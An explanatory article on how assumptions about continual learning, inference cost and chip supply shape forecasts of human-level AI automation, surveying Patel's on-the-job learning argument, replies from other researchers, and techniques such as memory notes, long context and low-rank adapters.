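# How assumptions about continual learning and deployment costs shape forecasts of human-level AI automation

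## What forecasts of human-level automation predict

A forecast of human-level automation estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will do most of the work that people now do for pay. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI companies all make these forecasts, usually by giving the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The event is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the predicted dates run from 2026 to the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve, but a good deal of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events.

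On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the model had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) tied the launch to that description. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive (2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median answer was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of past predictions, gave 2047.

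The panel used a much stricter definition. The AI had to be on sale, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The charter's phrase does not mention price. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. For questions about jobs, it helps to replace the term with three separate milestones.

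### Three milestones

The capability milestone comes when an AI system can do a given job, regardless of cost. The cost milestone comes when a system does the job for no more than a human worker's wage. The scale milestone comes when enough copies are running to do most of the work in the economy.

The first AI able to do a job may well be very expensive to run, because developers can often get an existing model through a harder task by letting it run for longer, for example by having it produce many candidate solutions and keep the best. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model of how AI automation would work through the economy, assumes that ten to a hundred times more computing per task can substitute for ten times more computing in training. At the upper figure, an existing model could do a task that would otherwise need a training run ten times larger than any so far, but the task would cost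 a hundred times as much to run as it would on a model of the right size. Beyond a few factors of ten, the substitution fails and only a larger training run will work.

Published definitions fall at different points along this line. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and used more than one milestone. For 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, they considered capability alone, asking when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve the task within a year if it chose to. For human-level AI, they added a cost condition, requiring machines to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They deliberately excluded scale by telling respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

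The same survey shows why it is risky to rely on any single date. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations, as opposed to all tasks, would be fully automatable, with the same conditions on price and feasibility. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, and they do not know why the two similar questions produced such different dates. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or the warm-up questions about truck drivers and surgeons may have shifted their expectations. They may also have read the question as requiring actual adoption, despite the instructions. If so, part of the gap arose because respondents were forecasting the scale milestone when asked about cost. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

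*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because one step of its forecast keeps the work fixed and changes only the price, speed and number of copies. To forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI could do the coding work of a leading AI company at human cost and speed. Then they added the time needed to reach the point where the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast. Under their full definition, the company must be able to run all these agents on 5% of its computing budget.

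Lifland's median estimate for the extra step was 6.9 months, Jurkovic's was 6, and that of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 13.5. Their 80% ranges extend to between three and four years. The estimates are for how long the step would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress, and they rely on past falls in the price of a given level of capability. An AI company also has relatively few engineers to replace, and it can run the AIs that replace them on chips in its own data centres. A forecast for the whole economy, such as the one Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made in 2023, has to include building the chips.

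Measurements of AI progress mostly concern capability. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, maintains the measure, and its latest report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The definition doesn't include price, so Lifland and Jurkovic added a rule that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They judged that this rule would not have changed METR's results in early 2025, when, by their reading, AI runs were about 30 times cheaper than human work on the median task. A model that needs days of running time and many retries might not keep that cost advantage.

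### What happens when a model runs

The systems in these forecasts are mostly large language models. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. During training, computers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until its output improves. Training is expensive, but the result is a file, and the owner can run any number of copies without paying for the training again. *GATE* therefore treats training as a fixed cost, much like research and development.

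Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and it costs money every time. The model handles text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chips compute with the model's weights and the text so far, including the user's instructions, any attached documents and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the text the model can process at one time. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every token, the machine stores an internal record of it called the KV cache, after the two kinds of number it holds, keys and values.

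Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained how models are served in a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A machine typically serves many users at once. They all share one set of weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache. The chips read the weights repeatedly but never write to them.

This is why a model in ordinary use does not change from one session to the next. Within a session the model can adapt a good deal, because a correction on page one is still in the context window on page ten. But nothing the user types alters the weights, so the adaptation is lost when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

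*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some products appear to remember their users because they place a summary of earlier sessions in the new context window. The summary takes up space there and loses detail each time the system compresses it again, and the model's weights don't change.

Providers could train new lessons into a model's weights, but they have reasons not to. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the practice of deploying AI agents with frozen weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Behrouz and colleagues add that full retraining is too expensive to repeat often, and that repeated cheaper updates tend to damage the model's existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When many companies share one set of weights, an update would also spread lessons from one company's files to all the others.

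### Two conditions for replacing workers

With these terms the cost and scale milestones turn into arithmetic. On cost, AI replaces a worker when

computing per hour of work × price of computing < hourly wage.

On scale, the limit is

number of workers replaced ≤ total computing capacity ÷ computing per worker.

The wage means everything an employer pays for an hour of work, and the computing includes failed attempts. A convenient unit of computing is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that *GATE* prices at about $30,000. *GATE* includes versions of both conditions. Its model economy automates a task only where the benefits exceed the costs, and it counts "digital workers" by dividing the computing available to run a task by the computing the task requires. A digital worker is AI output that matches one human's working day. Training uses the same chips,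 so capacity includes only the computing left after training.

Both conditions depend on how much computing the AI needs per unit of work. If a job turns out to need twice as many chips, the AI costs twice as much and the available chips can run only half as many copies of it.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an hour of office work costs an employer $30 and that an AI needs six H100 chips for an hour to do the same work. At $2 per chip-hour, the rough figure Pope uses, the AI costs $12. An eight-hour day of work takes 48 chip-hours, so two chips running around the clock can support one digital worker, provided some of the work can wait until night. Ten million chips then support five million digital workers. If there are 100 million office jobs, the chips could cover only one in twenty, even though AI costs less than half as much as a person. If capacity doubled every year, there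 would be enough chips for all the jobs in a little over four years.

All of this assumes that the AI can do the job without further training. Suppose the job depends on months of experience with one employer's systems and customers. If a model with fixed weights cannot learn the equivalent from its context window, AI has not passed the capability milestone for that job, however many copies the chips could run.

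Suppose developers solve the problem by giving each employer its own trained copy of the weights. Different employers can then no longer share one set of weights on one machine, so each hour of work may need more chips. For this assumption about serving cost, the table uses a tenfold penalty, chosen only for illustration.

| | One set of weights for all | Separate weights for each employer |
|---|---|---|
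| Computing per hour of work | 6 H100-hours | 60 H100-hours |
| Cost per hour of work | $12 | $120 |
| Chips per digital worker | 2 | 20 |
| Digital workers on 10 million chips | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Years to 100 million, if capacity doubles yearly | 4.3 | 7.6 |

An AI that costs $120 an hour is four times as expensive as a worker paid $30, too expensive to replace that worker. It would still meet the cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows up to five times the cost of human labour, or $150 an hour in this case. An expert could therefore correctly predict when AGI arrives under this definition, even if employers saw no reason to switch to it.

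The 4.3 and 7.6 years depend on the supply of chips, which starts at ten million and doubles every year. If each doubling took two years, they would become 8.6 and about 15 years. Better software would shorten them, because it both lowers the cost of an hour of work and lets the same chips run more copies. If the computing needed per hour of work halved every year while capacity doubled, the AI with separate weights would match the $30 wage after two years, and there would be enough copies for all 100 million jobs after a little less than four.

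The example holds the price of a chip-hour at $2, which is probably its least realistic feature. In *GATE*, the cost of each additional unit of computing rises steeply when the whole world tries to buy at once. Owners of scarce chips can also charge up to the value of the work the chips do. At six chip-hours per hour of work, the rental price could rise from $2 to $5 before the AI lost its advantage over a $30 wage. With only one digital worker for every twenty jobs, employers would have good reason to bid the price up. A forecaster who combines today's rental price with mass deployment is assuming that chip supply will keep pace with demand.

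## The argument that AI must learn on the job

The comparison of wages and chip costs assumed that AI can already do the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current models cannot do most office jobs because they cannot learn from doing the work. He made this argument in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, after spending, by his own estimate, more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show.

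Patel used the models to rewrite automatic transcripts, look for clips worth posting and help him draft essays, all short tasks with text as input and output. He gave them five out of ten and was most bothered that the score never rose. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months, but he had no way to give a model the same kind of general feedback and have the model retain it.

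Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added a point about training skills in advance, and he restated the whole case in August 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The argument has four premises:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
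2. A deployed model does not improve in this way, because it loses whatever it picked up when the session ends.
3. Written notes passed from one session to the next cannot carry a practised skill.
4. Training a model in each skill beforehand cannot fill the gap, because most jobs depend on skills particular to one firm, and often to one person or one day.

Patel concludes that AI will take over many tasks but few whole jobs until developers find a way for it to learn on the job. In June 2025, he estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had said on Patel's show that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

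### Whether notes can replace practice

Patel's best-known example is a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Patel argues that no student will learn to play Charlie Parker this way, however many take a turn, because at some point a brain has to absorb the experience. A model that starts each session by reading a file of notes is in the same position as the next student.

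He also gives examples from his own work. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. Its suggestions then became useful, but it lost his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses long sessions into a summary, and it sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

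Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that he wasn't sure even the saxophone example holds. He argued that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up far more, and build tools, and that the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. If a few of Patel's own paragraphs teach the model his essay style, Patel can save them and put them in the context window next time.

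This reply seems right about the essays. In Patel's own account, the model learns from text, and he lost the lesson only because the text wasn't carried over. The reply is weaker against the saxophone example. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could program a robot to play the instrument almost perfectly, but someone would have to do that engineering for every skill, which is the expense Patel is complaining about.

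Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel has mistaken a systems problem for a learning problem. Lambert knows of nobody who has put all the context of their job into a form a model can easily read. One model estimated that everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens. That would have fitted into the largest context windows of 2025, but he had never tried it. He expects more context and computing power to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the similar point that everything can, in theory, go in the context window, which Mowshowitz repeats in Don't Worry About the Vase's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

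*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the same idea, proposes that after each task the model write short notes that stay in its context window permanently, and longer documentation that it can look up on disk. Such notes work poorly today because they are hard to write. The model has to distinguish what it learned in the session from what it already knew, and guess how a fresh copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill directly by having a model finish a task and write its notes, giving the notes to a fresh copy working on similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the combined score minus a penalty for length. The proposal is a sketch that no experiment has tested yet.

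The essay also estimates how long the space for notes would last. It assumes a context window of a million tokens, with half kept free for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each leaving 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill the other half in 50 days. If the model can keep its notes to a tenth of that length, the space would last 500 days. Meanwhile, the developer releases a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. The weights stay the same for every customer, so the provider keeps the savings from sharing them.

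So there is probably enough room, but the calculation assumes that 1,000 tokens can hold what a worker learns from a task, which Patel denies. The assumption is easy to accept for a fact, such as that the company wants its correspondence in German, but much less obvious for an editor's judgement of which minute of an interview will hold an audience.

### Whether developers can train the skills in advance

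AI companies also add skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many practice tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. By December 2025, according to Patel, a supply chain of firms was creating practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that spending on these environments is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

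The dilemma is too simple, because a company that expects self-teaching models in four years still has reason to pay for skills it can sell now. Patel himself accepts that it is efficient to teach models common tools once, for everybody. His better argument concerns less common skills. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But no lab would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task, when it could correct a new colleague a few times instead.

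Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the original Dwarkesh Podcast essay that reinforcement learning could work much more like the way people learn on the job than Patel allows. People learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Developers could train an AI on the same signals, using colleagues' comments and the AI's own checks. The AI would learn worse than a person because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each example (lower sample efficiency). Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and says both are shrinking. He also thought that simple fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) with a bit of reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's podcast problems, but nobody offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

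How reassuring this is depends on how fast sample efficiency improves, because a firm can't supply internet-scale data about its own slides. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argued that models had improved mainly through more and better data, and that it was unclear whether they had become much better at learning from small amounts of it.

Mowshowitz instead looks at what employers already spend on people, many of whom take years to produce enough to justify their pay. He accepts an estimate, produced by an AI model, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of the learning on the job. Companies have put far less effort into training an AI for one position, and it makes sense for them to wait while each new model is better than the last. If progress stalled, they would have a reason to make that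 effort. This is a good objection to Patel's figure of 25%, which assumes that progress stops and employers go on using the models much as before.

### Whether AI has to learn like a person

Critics also dispute the premise about what makes people valuable. Lambert objects to using human labour as the standard. He compares the AI industry to engineers who are no longer trying to build a bird and are instead turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a more practical objection, arguing that companies would redesign work around what the models can do, and that AI would transform the economy even if it never learned on the job.

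Patel could accept much of this, because he defines AGI as a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A redesigned workplace in which AI does half the tasks would not meet that definition. But such a workplace matters a great deal for forecasts of lost jobs or wages, and it doesn't require AI to learn on the job.

Some well-known researchers agree with Patel that current models lack an important kind of learning, but they don't all mean the same kind. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But in his November 2025 interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he stressed that models are weak at generalisation, the ability to apply a lesson to cases unlike the examples. He said they "generalize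 dramatically worse than people". If that is the problem, letting a model update its weights on the job would not be enough, because it would still learn too little from each experience.

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were difficult but tractable. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, and Transformer reports his guess that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. Unlike Patel, he does not treat human learning as the goal. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Karpathy agreed that evolution had given animals their learning algorithms, but said that developers are trying to build useful things, not animals.

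Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes much further than either. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. They argue that anything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and that the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. In their view, training beforehand cannot provide that approximation, so the agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs.

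They don't think a longer context window would be enough. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn again by watching their feet, so the brain can replace knowledge that had been true for twenty years. He wants AI systems to have the same ability, which he says requires changing their weights. He counts the autocomplete model in Cursor, a programming tool, as a continual learner because the company updates the model's weights with data pooled from many users. But a user who wants to teach it something specific has to compete with everybody else's preferences.

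Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Javed adds that developers probably couldn't apply such an algorithm to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so even a working method would take a while to reach customers. Sutton also doubts that a system that has stopped learning can provide PhD-level expertise. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this view, because he makes an exception for games and mathematics, where the rules are known in advance. Office work has few such rules, so the exception would not cover most of it.

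### The dates, and why Patel changed his

In June 2025 Patel named two events on which he would take an even bet. In the first, an AI does his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. In the second, an AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person can in any white-collar role. After six months, for instance, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

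| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes end to end | 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns on the job like a person | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | AI learns on the job like a person | End of 2028 |
| Lambert | 2025 | Use of context that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 more years |
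| Douglas | By early 2026 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Sholto Douglas is a researcher at Anthropic. Mowshowitz said he would bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both events. Amodei gave no year, but said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In its March 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic had already predicted systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this advice.

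Some events in the table are more demanding than others. A product that remembers everything might satisfy Lambert and still fail Patel's video-editor test. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, made this distinction in late 2025. He thought continual learning, in the sense of a practically endless context with little loss of quality, was likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He used "first day on the job" for the other problem, which is becoming good at the obscure things that one particular position involves. He thinks this requires reinforcement learning aimed at those things, and that a long memory will not provide the skill.

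Nesov therefore expects that endless context alone would not bring AGI forward within 2026 to 2028. The models of late 2025 did not learn well enough from their context to work around their other weaknesses, and reinforcement learning gave them superhuman skill only in the narrow areas where developers applied it. A longer memory would not remove either limit. He makes an exception for an AI that runs reinforcement learning on itself to add new skills. He also grants that long memory could increase adoption and so help pay for much larger data centres by 2028 to 2030, in which case it would speed up the supply of chips before it improved ability much. Models have improved a lot since he wrote, so his judgement of how well they learn from context may be out of date, but his distinction between longer memory and new skills is still useful.

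Patel shortened his own forecast in November 2026. A year earlier, he had considered whether companies could first build an automated AI researcher and then have a million copies of it work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that had defeated people for the better part of a century. Patel (2026) now accepts a version of this plan in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it would take the better part of a decade.

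Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI systems were failing at high-school competition problems, but they later solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. They did it largely by persisting and connecting ideas from different areas, and Patel thinks those abilities are even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year before, and that most of the speedup probably came from its use of AI.

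Patel still holds that current models can't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he no longer assumes that people would have to supply the missing ability at the usual pace of research. Kokotajlo had challenged that assumption in his 2025 reply, arguing that once AI speeds up AI research, an advance that seems due in 2032 may arrive in 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that by late November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, on the other side of that debate, put his median for full automation at 2040.

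A weakness of the new argument is that the automated researchers would need a quick measure of learning on the job, because AI systems do best where they can check their results quickly. Patel suggests testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That takes hours, whereas finding out whether an editor has come to understand an audience takes six months, and the result is hard to score. A system that learns new games quickly may also learn new jobs quickly, but nobody has shown this. Lambert (2026) has a related doubt in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research in a few years, and he expects this to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to produce models that are "dramatically different in nature". Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the recent shift towards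 earlier dates is broadly correct, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people are overreacting.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

This argument assumes that companies have kept their office workers because AI lacks something, but companies may simply be slow to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI capabilities will. They still call the technology transformative. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

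Patel dismissed this kind of explanation in December 2025 as "cope". He argued, following the researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so new workers need not take long to absorb. An AI with the same abilities should, in his view, fit in even faster, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could hire a thousand more without risk. He added that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could replace them.

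Patel's own business is some evidence for his side. He wanted the tools to work and, as the owner, needed no one's approval to use them, yet he still paid a person to edit transcripts. However, this is one case with the models of mid-2025, and if Greenblatt is right, a customer willing to fine-tune a model could have solved the problem. The comparison with immigrants also leaves out the contracts, supervisors, insurance and courts that employers already have for human workers and would not have for an equally able AI.

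Patel names programming as the exception to AI's limited value so far. A model has less to learn on the job there, because most of what a programmer needs to know is already written down and automatic tests quickly show whether the code works. But programmers also change their tools more readily than people in most other professions. Either difference could explain why programmers adopted AI early, so the exception doesn't settle whether AI must learn on the job.

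The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a firm spends a year writing down its procedures for a model because the model cannot pick them up by doing the work, as a new employee would. In the statistics, the firm looks like a slow organisation.

### What would separate the views

One useful experiment would put new employees and AI systems in the same jobs for six months and track their error rates. Some of the AI systems would have fixed weights and a complete, well-organised record of all earlier work. Others would also keep training on that work. If the systems with fixed weights improved as steadily as the people, Lambert and *Prosaic Continual Learning* would be right. Patel's argument implies that those systems would pick up the facts in the first weeks and then level off while the people kept improving.

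If the systems that also trained on the job kept pace with the people, fixed weights would have been the obstacle. If they levelled off too, Sutskever's diagnosis of poor generalisation would look more plausible, at least for the training methods in the experiment. The jobs should include skills unlike anything in the models' training, to test Nesov's distinction. Changing a long-standing procedure halfway through would test Javed's point, since a system that relied on notes might keep going back to the old one.

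Comparing firms that use the same models can help explain slow adoption. New, owner-run companies have few old procedures to protect and every reason to save on wages. If they use AI instead of hiring office workers, while large established competitors keep hiring, then the main obstacle is how established firms are organised. If the new companies also keep hiring people for work that AI supposedly can do, even when the AI has all the records it needs and costs less than the wage, the models probably lack something the work requires.

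## How a deployed model can keep learning

Developers can keep what a deployed model learns as text and put it in the context window, or they can train it into the weights. Text leaves the model as it was, so anyone can delete a bad lesson. Training can change anything from a small add-on to every weight in the model, and changing more weights generally puts more of the model's existing knowledge at risk.

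### Notes and retrieved memory

Besides summaries of earlier sessions, a product can store other kinds of text for its model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, describes some of them. Programming agents load a file of project instructions whenever they start. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a larger store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

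When a model learns by saving notes, its weights stay the same and the notes last until someone deletes them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that people can inspect such a memory and in principle reverse it, whereas changes to weights are hard to audit. The notes can also be kept when the model that wrote them is replaced. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem used software that turned feedback on each task into short written rules and retrieved them for later tasks. Two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded more often as the rules accumulated, and each did better with the other's rules than with none. The three researchers work for a company that sells memory systems, so they have an interest in the result.

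A correct note can still do harm if it appears in the prompt for a task it doesn't apply to. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that learns a rule for repairing one type of bug. If all tasks share one memory, the rule can appear in prompts about quite different bugs.

Rewriting a model's instructions can cause a kind of forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted the small open model Qwen3-8B to three unrelated subjects in turn: software tools, financial questions and biology. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions and kept the versions that scored best. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA adapted the instructions to biology.

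Retrieval also falls short when a model finds the right page but lacks the skill to use it. The software company C3 AI has an in-house system for organising code that doesn't appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised this to around 60% for frontier models, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI published these figures to explain why it trains its own models, but they fit Patel's complaint that reading about a skill is different from having it.

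### Very long context

If the context window is long enough, a developer can keep the full record of earlier work in it instead of summaries. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages, and some models now accept more than a million tokens. The model can use a new lesson on the next task and look up exact details. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard model found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 99% of the time.

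What a model learns from a record in its context window lasts only while the record stays there. For every new token, the chips must also read the KV cache for all the earlier ones, so each token costs more as the record grows. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests a more basic limit. When a model learns from context, it may only be able to recombine abilities it already has, and forming new ones may require changing its weights. This is a conjecture, and Patel and Lambert disagree about a similar question.

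### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a lesson into the weights saves space in the context window, but the new lesson can damage old ones. A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts how many days a customer will take to pay an invoice. It adds one weight if the customer is overseas and another if the customer is new, and both start at zero.

In the first lesson, a new overseas customer paid after 10 days, so training raises both the new-customer weight and the overseas weight to 5. In the second, a long-standing overseas customer paid after 2 days. Only the overseas weight affects this prediction, and training lowers it to 2. The model now gets the second case right, but it predicts 2 + 5 = 7 days for the first instead of 10. An overseas weight of 2 and a new-customer weight of 8 would fit both cases. Training on the second lesson alone cannot produce these weights, because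 that lesson contains no information about new customers. If the developer alternates between the two lessons, the weights gradually approach 2 and 8. Researchers call this method rehearsal or replay.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the same effect in a real language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use the facts as well as recite them, for example by working out that a Zorvathine vessel could not hold liquid nitrogen.

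The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when each lesson repeated the same sentence, and 46% when each lesson used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although its answers were marked more leniently.

Even when the model failed every question about a fact, the original sentence kept a median of 69% of the log-probability boost from training. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact from a later lesson. How well the model remembered the original fact depended much more on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts than on how they had taught the original one. After ten further lessons, the model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact if those lessons were repetitive, and 44 to 48% if they were varied.

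Even with the varied lessons, the model's average score on a small set of unrelated tests, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81% to 62% after 20 lessons. A new employee might learn 20 facts in a morning. However, most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned, so ordinary facts about a company might be easier to add.

A model forgets much less if it rehearses earlier material alongside each new lesson. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), retention of the first task after five later updates was 84.8% with rehearsal and 19.3% without it. The model still recalled only 31% of 3,000 facts learned in sequence, compared with 61.2% when it trained on all of them at once. The amount of material to rehearse also grows as the model learns more.

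### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, limits how much training can change. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix *W* and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new matrix = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 2,048 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they contain 131,072 + 32,768 = 163,840 weights, slightly less than 1% as many as *W*. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the adapter can change every entry of *W*, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Implementations usually also multiply *BA* by a fixed scaling factor.

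A firm supplies examples of its work, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. The provider can store each customer's adapter as a small file, though using it adds some cost to serving the model. The adapter lasts as long as the base model stays in service, but it won't normally work with a successor, so the firm has to train a new one. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

While the adapter is active, it can still interfere with old abilities. O'Neill and colleagues used rank-16 adapters in their main experiment and merged each one into the weights before the next lesson. They also tried making successive adapters change the model in more separate directions, but this didn't clearly improve retention. According to Lorica, simple LoRA training at Thomson Reuters improved the company's models on the intended tasks, but their other capabilities got worse.

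### How little a day's work teaches

An adapter trained on one worker's day would have very little to learn from. Suppose an AI finishes ten tasks and finds out only whether each succeeded. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results, so the day provides at most ten bits of information for setting the 163,840 weights in the adapter for that one matrix.

Reinforcement learning usually gets around this by having a model attempt the same task several times. GRPO, a widely used method, then strengthens the choices the model made in the attempts that scored above average. An employer can't easily arrange this because, for example, a client receives only one proposal and nobody scores the alternatives.

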